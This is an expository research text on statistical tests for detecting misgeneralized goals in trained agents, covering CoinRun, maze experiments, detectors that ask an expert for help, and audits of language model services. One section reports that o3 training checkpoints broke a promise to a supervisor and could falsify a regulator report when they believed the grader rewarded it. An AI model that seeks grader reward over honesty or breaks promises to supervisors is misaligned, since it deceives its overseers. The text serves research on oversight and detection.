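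Trajectories may come in clusters. If ten people each play ten games, games by the same person resemble one another, so the tester should shuffle labels between people, keeping each person's games together. If the policy and the demonstrator have each played the same levels once, the tester can swap their labels within each level, which prevents differences in difficulty from adding noise. Five levels give 2⁵ = 32 labelings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or 2/32 for a statistic such as the MMD, which stays the same when every label is swapped.

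### Many behaviors and many checkpoints

Developers will usually want to test more than one behavior. If a policy matches its demonstrator and a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent.

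With a Bonferroni correction, the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of tests. To keep 80 percent power, a one-sided comparison of two averages needs about 2.2 times as much data with 20 tests as with one, and 3.6 times as much with 1,000. This is why testing each coordinate separately does so well in the earlier table when the whole difference lies in one coordinate. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that many separate tests with this correction performed about as well as the MMD.

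The Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary when behaviors are closely related, such as speed and distance covered. A permutation test can account for this. The tester shuffles the trajectories many times, each time recomputing all 20 statistics on a common scale and keeping the largest. A behavior counts as different only if its original statistic exceeds 95 percent of these maxima.

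If a few false alarms are acceptable, the developer can instead limit their expected share among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 20 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. It flags the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, along with every smaller one. This keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below 5 percent if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

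The same problem arises when a developer tests many checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. With 200 checkpoints, the Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.00025. A permutation test then needs at least 3,999 random shuffles, because its smallest possible p-value with w shuffles is 1/(w + 1). The developer can also divide the 5 percent unequally, for example by reserving 4 percent for the checkpoint intended for release and sharing the remaining 1 percent among the others. If monitoring has no planned end, the developer needs sequential tests, which stay valid however often the results are checked.

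Comparing every checkpoint with the same demonstrations makes the results dependent, which the Bonferroni correction allows for. But if the developer releases the checkpoint with the highest p-value, that checkpoint may have passed partly by luck. Adjusting the training until the test stops rejecting causes a similar problem, because the demonstrations have then influenced the policy and are no longer held out. In both cases, the developer needs a final test on demonstrations that weren't used to choose the checkpoint or adjust the training.

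## Which inputs can reveal a wrong goal?

If the intended goal and a proxy goal call for the same behavior on every test input, more data and better features cannot help tell them apart. Suppose one policy pursues the intended goal and responds exactly as the demonstrator does, while another pursues the proxy goal. Both policies then have the response distribution q(y|x) = p(y|x) wherever the test input distribution t(x) is positive.

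A test uses n inputs xᵢ, the demonstrator's responses yᵢ and the policy's responses ŷᵢ. With either policy, the probability of a particular dataset is

t(x₁)p(y₁|x₁)q(ŷ₁|x₁) × … × t(xₙ)p(yₙ|xₙ)q(ŷₙ|xₙ),

and every factor is the same for both policies. A test is a rule that turns a dataset into a decision, perhaps with the help of random numbers. Since every dataset has the same probability whichever policy produced it, so does a rejection. For the policy with the intended goal, a rejection is a false alarm. The power to detect the proxy goal therefore equals the false-alarm rate, for any test and any sample size.

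This assumes that each goal fully determines the behavior. If a goal leaves a choice, for instance between two equally short routes, the policies may choose differently, and a test with a large sample would detect the difference. But two policies that share the intended goal could differ in the same way, so detecting the difference would provide no evidence about goals.

### Rare distinguishing inputs

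Distinguishing inputs may exist but be rare. If a random test input is distinguishing with probability ε, then a sample of n inputs contains none with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The test cannot separate the two policies on such a sample, so its power is at most the false-alarm rate plus 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 100 inputs, ε = 0.001 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the power is at most about 14.5 percent.

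Even when the sample contains some distinguishing inputs, the others can dilute the difference. Suppose that in 95 percent of CoinRun levels the coin is at the right-hand end, and the levels are so hard that the player and the agent each reach it half the time. In the other 5 percent, the coin is on a ledge, and the player takes it 70 percent of the time while the agent takes it, by accident, 50 percent of the time. Over all levels, the player takes 51 percent of the coins and the agent 50 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points in the ledge levels to 1 point overall.

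For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of levels needed on each side is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 39,000 levels for the pooled comparison, but only about 90 if the tester uses ledge levels alone. A tester who cannot build ledge levels can draw about 1,800 random ones, keep the roughly 90 with a ledge and ignore the rest. Knowing which levels matter cuts the work by a factor of more than 20.

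The rule for keeping a level must not depend on what happened in the runs being compared. Suppose the player and the agent behave alike, and each takes the coin 90 percent of the time. In about 90 of 1,000 levels, the player will take the coin and the agent will miss it by chance. If the tester keeps only those levels and compares the same runs, the player will have about 90 coins and the agent none. In fresh runs on the same levels, each would take about 81. A tester can use past behavior to choose promising inputs, but needs new runs for the test itself.

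### Breaking correlations by hand

The most direct way to find distinguishing inputs is to list the things that always occurred together in training, then separate them. Langosco and colleagues did this in two maze games. In one, a mouse was trained to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse went to the corner instead.

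They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A tester who moves the cheese only slightly may therefore miss the problem, because going to the corner would still bring the mouse close to the cheese.

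The other is the maze where agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The agents couldn't rely on location, because the objects were in random places in both training and testing. The figure comes from 102 cases and excludes those where the agent had to cross the red line to get to the gem.

In the test that separated color from shape, the objects also differed in how visible they were to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This made line-shaped objects invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view. In a simplified maze where both objects were always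 visible, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility did not fully explain the preference. A tester should check an altered input in the form the agent receives, which may differ from what a person sees on the screen.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 versions of one maze, keeping the walls and starting point the same and moving only the cheese. They colored each square by the agent's score when the cheese was there, which produced a map of the positions the agent handled correctly. Comparing such a map with a demonstrator's would show where the two differ, without noise from differences between mazes.

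### Environments that identify a goal

A tester with many candidate goals can choose environments that rule out as many as possible. This idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behavior the reward it is maximizing. But many reward functions usually explain the same behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part experiments can remove.

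Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward in every state, does not change the best behavior in any environment, so a tester can treat such reward functions as the same goal. Other reward functions have the same best behavior in the environments observed so far but not in every possible one. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and Langosco and colleagues link it to goal misgeneralization.

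In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y on that path. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it must value y, and the distances show roughly how much.

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose one from each pair. All pairs fit into one environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the most valuable state. A similar search finds the least valuable one. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the most or the least valuable state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent,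 which reveals the state's value. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes about 20 environments. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for them: at each step, choose the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this rule needs only modestly more environments than the best possible strategy. They also show that a single environment may reveal little. In their simulated 10 × 10 mazes, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, even the best of 100 single mazes gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 points for some square.

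The theory assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which a trained network may not do in an unfamiliar one. It also requires someone to describe the environment as a list of states that an agent might value. But the greedy rule is useful even with an informal list of goals. If a tester suspects "go right", "go to the wall" and "go to the nearest enemy" as proxies for "get the coin", a level where all four goals lead to different places is more informative than one that separates only two of them.

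### Searching for high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an algorithm to find distinguishing levels without a list of suspected proxies. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the highest return any policy could earn on a level minus what the current policy earns. Regret is high when an agent capably runs to the wrong place, but zero on an unsolvable level, because no policy could do better. In minimax-regret training, an adversary keeps choosing high-regret levels for the policy to train on.

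Ordinary training provably may ignore rare distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 in average return, so any training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. By contrast, a policy within 0.01 of the minimax-regret optimum is also within 0.01 of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

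The experiments used three maze games. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With ordinary training on random levels, agents learned the proxy unless this share was about 10 percent in the corner and chest games, or about 1 percent in the dish game.

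They compared this with two kinds of adversary. One sampled random levels and kept those with the highest regret for further training. The other also made small random edits to such levels, such as moving a wall. When the editing adversary used the exact regret, agents largely avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. In the two cheese games, training with either adversary took about twice as long as ordinary training.

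Exact regret is rarely available because it requires knowing the best possible return. An estimate that is easier to compute uses the highest return achieved so far on that level instead. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. The levels that distinguished the two goals had few chests, so agents seldom earned a high return there by chance, and the best return so far was too low to reveal their regret.

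The search also depends on which levels the adversary can reach. If no training level is distinguishing, an adversary that only samples and keeps levels will never find one. The editing adversary could still find one, but only if its edits can make changes such as moving the cheese off the dish.

A tester could use high-regret levels as test inputs, but high regret may reflect a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. This method also assumes a reliable reward, and a tester who has one could detect poor behavior without a demonstrator. A tester with only a demonstrator could search for levels where the policy departs most from the demonstrator's behavior, but would need a new demonstration for every level the search considers.

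### Disagreement between trained systems

Retraining a policy from different random starting points can reveal distinguishing inputs without a reward or a demonstrator. If the resulting policies behave alike in training but differ on a new input, the training did not determine what to do on that input.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut the time for one training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and they trained over 1,000 agents in it. The agents in each experiment differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by the number of steps needed to reach an object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. An agent heading for one object crossed the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they treated reaching an object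 first in 80 percent of levels as a full preference for it.

Of 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others chose the gem, and most remained skillful.

The way computers store color explains this. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and the choice seems arbitrary. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The apparent preference for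 color over shape was largely a preference for one color channel. Few testers would have suspected an agent of pursuing objects that are bright in the red channel.

Disagreement between policies does not reveal a proxy they all share. Langosco and colleagues found consistent behavior across random seeds in all their experiments, so retrained CoinRun agents would agree on running past the coin. Rare preferences are also easy to miss. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skillful. If 1 training run in 500 produces such an agent, 100 runs have only an 18 percent chance of including one, and developers cannot afford to train a leading language model even a few dozen times.

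A tester can train models to disagree instead of relying on random seeds to produce disagreement. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, did this to check whether a classifier was receiving inputs unlike its training data. They trained new classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it on a small set of new inputs. Agreement took priority, because disagreeing on every new input counted for less than getting one more training example right. If the new inputs resemble the training data, the new classifiers cannot easily disagree on them without also making mistakes on familiar data.

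The test repeats the procedure on unseen inputs of the familiar kind and compares the two sets of results. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it detected a change at the 5 percent significance level, next to the best result from seven earlier methods. The version shown measures the uncertainty of the averaged predictions of the original and new classifiers.

| New inputs | Ginsberg and colleagues: 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | Best earlier method: 10 inputs | 20 | 50 |
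|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos from a repeated data collection | 35 | 56 | 92 | 33 | 52 | 74 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 62 | 89 |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 45 | 88 | 100 | 15 | 51 | 98 |

These results concern unfamiliar inputs to classifiers, not wrong goals. But a tester could adapt the method by training a second policy to match the first on all demonstrated levels and act differently on new ones. In CoinRun, the second policy could learn to go for the coin, which would show that the training levels are consistent with both that goal and running right. This could work even if every ordinary training run produced an agent that runs right.

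The method can also find disagreements that don't matter. A flexible network can learn to act differently on almost any input if it trains for long enough. Ginsberg and colleagues found that their classifiers eventually disagreed on nearly everything, including familiar kinds of input. Disagreement shows only that the training data permit different behavior, not which behavior is right or whether the original policy has learned the wrong one.

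### Changing what a language model believes

Changing the task is not enough to distinguish some proxy goals from the intended one. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader that scores the model's answers. A model may learn to seek high scores from the grader instead of doing what its developers or users want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both goals lead to the same answers. Comparing answers on correctly graded tasks therefore cannot detect the difference, as argued at the start of this section.

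In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the two goals predict different answers by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model seeks the grader's approval, the two copies should write code differently, each in the style its grader rewards.

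The documents have to describe both preferences. In early experiments, when the documents described only one, models assumed that others would share it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. The preferences are described in documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognize it as a test.

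The researchers first tested the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. In nearly all comparisons, the method correctly identified whom the model had learned to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think the extra training was too weak to overcome this.

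They then studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. These checkpoints had received no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool that it needed to complete its assignment. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per case.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
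|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. On average across 14 sets of tasks about programming style, the grader's influence also increased during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

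This comparison needs no demonstrator, because both sides are copies of the same model. Its null hypothesis is that reversing the two preferences leaves the model's behavior unchanged. If the model simply kept its promises, both copies would behave the same way. The difference between the copies also excludes any side effect of the extra training that they share. For example, both sets of documents in the promise task discussed honesty, and the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set than before.

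A small gap is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times to get reliable results, and their models did not always recall the new beliefs during complex tasks. They therefore caution that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the method failed. The upward trend also comes from a single training run. But the promise experiment is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, which ordinary graded tasks could not have shown.

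### Who supplies the correct behavior

Most other comparisons need a reference for the correct behavior on distinguishing inputs, which existing demonstrations rarely cover. A developer can supply this reference by collecting new demonstrations, asking a mentor or writing a rule.

New demonstrations show what the demonstrator actually does and how much their behavior varies. They also take the most work per input. In the ledge example, the player would have to play about 90 new levels, and more to test for a second proxy. If the inputs involve rare or dangerous situations, such as a car sliding off the road, the developer may also need a simulator.

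A mentor answers questions about particular situations, as the demonstrator does in DAgger. One answer takes less time than a whole game, and the mentor can answer for situations that a good driver would never get into. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert. Asking an expert may be the only option if no distinguishing inputs are available before deployment. But the mentor has to be available when the questions come up, and people don't always act as they say they would. A single answer also doesn't show how much the demonstrator's behavior would vary, which matters for a test that compares whole distributions.

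Once written, a rule such as "take the coin if you can reach it" can be applied to each new input with no extra work. If the rule also specifies the expected success rate, only the policy's responses vary by chance. In the ledge example, if the tester knew that the correct rate was 70 percent, about 45 runs of the agent would be enough, and no human would have to play.

Writing the rule takes work. To calculate the best possible return in their chest game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. For tasks like driving or writing, nobody can specify the best behavior this completely. A rule can still cover one important point, such as never breaking a promise to a supervisor, and leave the rest to people. The developer could apply it to every run and use human demonstrations only where the rule gives no clear answer. But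 the rule's author may overlook the same situations as the person who designed the training.

### Training on distinguishing inputs

A developer who has distinguishing inputs and knows the correct behavior on them can also use them for training. Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in just 2 percent of levels ran past it much less often, and a larger share helped more. Specifying the correct behavior took no extra work here, because the game already gave a reward for the coin wherever it was.

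The 2 percent figure is not a general rule, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10 percent in two of their three games. But both results suggest that a small share of the right inputs can do more to prevent the problem than a large number of ordinary ones. CoinRun's 100,000 varied training levels had not prevented it.

A developer who trains on distinguishing inputs needs to keep others for testing. Holding out random levels is not enough if they resemble the new training levels. An agent that has practiced taking coins from ledges may collect coins from new ledges and still ignore a coin in a pit. Holding out a whole kind of distinguishing input is safer because it tests whether the agent learned the goal or just another special case.

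This remedy may not work against reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will also earn a high reward on the new tasks, so training doesn't push it toward a different goal. If the grader can be fooled on those tasks, more training may even strengthen the reward-seeking.

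## Has detection worked on agents known to pursue the wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent is a good test case for detectors because researchers already know that it runs for the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. They have tried several detectors on it, with little success. These detectors look for unfamiliar inputs or for signs that the agent is uncertain. None compares the agent's actions with a demonstrator's, so their poor results are only indirect evidence about whether such a comparison would work.

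### Asking an expert for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At any step, it could hand control to the expert for that step only.

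If an agent asks for help at every step, the expert plays the whole level. The researchers therefore compared detectors when the agent asked for help on the same share of steps.

Five of the detectors used the agent's action probabilities, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should be unsure what to do. One made the agent ask for help when the probability of its most likely action was low, and another used the probability of the action it had sampled. Two more applied the same tests to the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The fifth made the agent ask when the probabilities were spread over many actions. The researchers set the thresholds using each signal's values on ordinary levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent would ask whenever it was less certain than on 80 percent of ordinary steps.

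With that threshold, the agent asked on very nearly 20 percent of steps on the altered levels, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. Overall, the agent was about as certain of its actions after the coin had moved as before, so a test comparing the share of uncertain steps on ordinary and altered levels would have found almost no difference.

With each of the five detectors, the agent scored higher than it did without the expert's help, even when it asked rarely, and no detector was significantly better than the others. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than agents using any of the detectors, so the detectors' timing was worse than random.

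The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible, then scores each new observation by its distance from the center. One version received the game image, and the other received the agent's internal features from the second-to-last layer of its network. The version with internal features did clearly better than the detectors based on action probabilities, and the version with images did only slightly better than them. Neither did better than asking at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out among the varied backgrounds, ground colors and monsters.

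### Alarms after the mistake

The agent asked for help most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what differed from training. One likely reason is that ordinary levels ended when the agent reached the coin next to the wall, so it had little experience of being there with the game still running. An agent that asks at random spreads its requests over the whole level, so it makes some of them while the coin is still ahead.

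*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic behavior, which a monitor should catch as quickly as possible, from a steady failure to make progress, which takes longer to recognize. The CoinRun agent shows neither problem before it reaches the wall, because it moves smoothly and makes good progress, although toward the wrong place.

*Generative Control as Optimization* (2026) measures how early an alarm comes by the share of the episode that remains. On unfamiliar robot tasks, its best detector raised the alarm with 44 percent of the episode left on average. For an agent pursuing a wrong goal, the time between the alarm and the mistake would be a more useful measure. If the agent passes the coin halfway through a level, an alarm with 44 percent of the level left comes too late.

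### Do the agent's features represent the coin?

To see how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, this time on the altered levels. Developers usually can't do this, because they don't know in advance how the situation will change. Both policies far outperformed every detector and random asking, and also outscored the expert playing alone.

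The policy that received the game image asked for help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, which was a good strategy because many coins lay on ledges and the expert could guide the landing.

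Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin, so no detector built on those features could detect that it had moved. This fits the finding by Shah and colleagues that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's reward. That evidence is indirect, though, because the policy that used the features scored well by responding to ledges and would have had little use for information about the coin even if the features contained it. A more direct check would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is in view.

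### A clock as a detector

Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, summarizes a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues that was not yet public. In this version, once the agent asks for help, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level. The baseline asks at the start of a level with a fixed probability, so its average score lies on a straight line between the agent's and the expert's. A detector beats this line only if it picks the right levels to ask for help on.

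Deep SVDD and a method using an ensemble of networks did not beat the line. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step.

The second method works because levels take longer when the agent fails. Suppose the agent asks for help with probability 0.002 at each step. A level with an easy coin takes 50 steps, so the chance that the agent asks during it is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 percent. If the agent misses the coin and stays at the wall until step 500, the chance is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Plaut describes the rule as asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

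This clock is a poor early warning. If the agent passes the missed coin at step 25, about 92 percent of the alarms in those levels come afterward. Late alarms still help in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm and the expert can go back for the coin. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. A clock would be nearly useless there, because the level would probably end before it triggered an alarm.

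Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. There was also limited room for improvement, because even the agent without help averaged more than 8 of the 10 possible points in Plaut's chart. This means it took the coin in over 80 percent of levels, presumably because most coins lay on its way.

Anyone who tests a detector should compare it with a simple baseline that uses only a step's position in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies AI agents that miss their goal without producing an error or a crash. In its benchmark, the step where a run goes wrong tends to come near the end, which such baselines can exploit.

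### Detection in other environments

Random asking also did well on a wider range of tasks. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Detectors based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments.

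They also trained policies for when to ask for help on the test environments. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to perform a task may not develop features that show when it needs help.

Few of these results are about wrong goals. The benchmark's CoinRun levels, for example, differ from the training levels in difficulty but not in where the coin is, so an agent that fails on them may just lack skill.

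A loss of skill can be much easier to detect. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, studied a simulated walking robot controlled from camera images. Making its torso three or five times as heavy reduced its score to about 26, compared with over 900 under some milder changes. A simple detector, set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of normal cases, caught more than 95 percent of cases at every torso weight tested, including three weights not used to set it up.

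Making the robot's torso heavier hardly changed how the scene looked, but the detector received short sequences of frames, and a robot that can barely walk presumably moves very differently. The CoinRun agent keeps moving as it did in training, so almost the only difference a detector could use is the position of a small yellow object.

Zhao also tested a simpler rule, based on distance from typical normal observations, on changes it had not been set up for. When a change in friction or damping left the robot walking well, the rule classed about 99 percent of cases as normal, as a developer would want. But when a change to the robot's actuators cut its score to about 63, the rule still classed 46 percent of cases as normal.

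After recognizing a change, the robot also needed a way to walk. Zhao's best learned corrections raised its score of about 26 by only 5 to 8 points. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the expert could supply the right action as soon as the agent requested help.

### Reading the policy instead

A developer may be able to find a wrong goal by reading the policy, without waiting for an alarm. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a policy as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

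The agent solved this task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, which was enough to reach the corner. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree had suggested it would. After retraining with random positions, it could solve such levels.

Reading the tree didn't require a demonstrator or a large sample, and it showed which inputs to test. But someone had to know what a correct policy should contain. The agent also got stuck instead of capably going somewhere else, so by Langosco and colleagues' distinction its failure was at least partly a loss of capability.

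It is unclear how widely this approach can be used. Across five control tasks, Marton's trees averaged about 50 nodes, few enough for a person to read. But in a lunar landing task, the tree scored −57 and an ordinary neural network scored 241. Copying a trained network into a tree doesn't solve the problem, because the copy may behave differently. In the same task, the better of two such copies scored −150, so reading it would reveal little about the network. A tree would also be much harder to read if it had to test thousands of separate pixels in CoinRun, instead of objects on squares as in the grid task.

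### What a paired test would have seen

No published study appears to have statistically compared the actions of an agent known to pursue the wrong goal with an expert's actions. Trinh and colleagues' setup would allow this comparison, because their expert is a network that can respond to any situation the agent gets into. At each step, the tester would record the agent's action and sample one from the expert for the same frame, but carry out only the agent's. The agent's features would not need to represent the coin, because the expert's actions depend on where the coin is.

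The table shows the probable results of such a comparison on a level where the coin is on a ledge. The last column gives Trinh and colleagues' results for the detectors based on action probabilities.

| Where the agent is | Agent's action | Expert's likely action | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin not yet in view | Runs right | Runs right | Not reported separately |
| Coin within reach | Runs on | Jumps for the coin | Rare |
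| Coin just behind, still in view | Runs on | Turns back | Not reported separately |
| At the right-hand wall | Stays near the wall | Turns back, if it has learned to search | Most frequent |

The difference first appears at the jump, before the agent has missed the coin. Suppose the expert jumps on 90 percent of ledge levels and the agent, by chance, on 20 percent. If they behaved alike, then on levels where only one of them jumped, it would be equally likely to be either. If the expert was the one that jumped on all five of five such levels, the one-sided p-value would be 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. With ten ledge levels, the test has a power of about 89 percent at the 0.05 level.

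If the coin is out of the agent's way in a fifth of random levels, a tester would need to generate about 50 levels to find ten like this. The tester could run this comparison before deployment, and so warn of the problem before the agent misses a coin that matters.

Within a single level, the test would usually raise an alarm only after the agent had missed the coin. The choice to jump may last only one frame, and one pair of actions cannot give a p-value below 1/2. But once the agent has passed the coin, the evidence builds up quickly. Suppose the expert moves left on 90 percent of the frames where the coin is still in view, and the agent does so on 5 percent. Collecting five frames on which only one of them moves left takes about six frames on average, and the expert is the one moving left in all five about 97 percent of the time. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of this is again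 1/32. The alarm would come shortly after the mistake, probably long before the agent reached the wall.

Dependence between neighboring frames does not invalidate this test, because if the agent and expert respond alike to the current frame, a disagreement is equally likely in either direction, whatever happened earlier in the run.

However, the coin has to stay in view for long enough. Once it has left the screen, an expert that responds only to the current frame may have no information that it passed a coin, and might run right to look for one, just like the agent.

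The tester can raise an alarm sooner when both policies are networks, because their action probabilities can be read directly. If the expert assigns jumping a probability of 90 percent and the agent assigns it 20 percent, the gap is visible before either acts. The tester would need to know how large a gap is normal, since two networks trained separately will differ slightly. The tester could record the largest gap on each of many ordinary levels and set the alarm threshold at the value that 95 percent of those gaps fall below. A human expert could not provide such probabilities, so the tester would have to compare sampled actions instead.

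Asking the expert about every frame is practical in a test of 50 levels, but Trinh and colleagues' method is meant to ask rarely. Asking at random is a compromise, because each request gives the expert's action for a frame where the agent has already sampled its own. The experiment with random asking therefore produced the pairs of actions that a statistical test needs, but Trinh and colleagues do not report comparing them.

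The pairs are usable only if the rule for asking does not depend on the actions being compared, as when choosing levels for a test. One of their detectors fails this condition because it triggers a request when the agent has drawn an improbable action.

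## What do statistical audits of language models show?

The paired comparison that is missing for CoinRun is well developed for language models. Many customers use a model through a company that runs it, and they cannot see which model produces the answers. The company can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantizing the right one (storing its weights with fewer bits). An auditor can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The trusted copy corresponds to the demonstrator and the service to the policy. These audits show how small a difference in text the tests can detect and how easily harmless differences trigger them, although they don't look for wrong goals.

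### Comparing answers to the same prompt

*Model Equality Testing* computes a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Hamming kernel. For two answers to the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions at which they have the same token, so "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat there" score 2. It returns 0 for answers to different prompts. The kernel is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ.

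With this kernel, the squared MMD for one prompt is the sum of (pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v))² over all positions i and tokens v, where pᵢ(v) is the probability that the reference model puts token v at position i, and qᵢ(v) is the same probability for the service. Suppose the reference model begins with "The" 60 percent of the time and "A" 40 percent, while the service begins with each half the time. The first position then contributes 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

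The formula also shows that the kernel cannot detect differences in how words at different positions are combined. Suppose two models are asked whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answers "Yes, safe" or "No, dangerous" equally often, and the other answers "Yes, dangerous" or "No, safe" equally often. The distribution of words at each position is the same for both models, so the squared MMD is 0, although the second model contradicts itself every time. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but they need more data.

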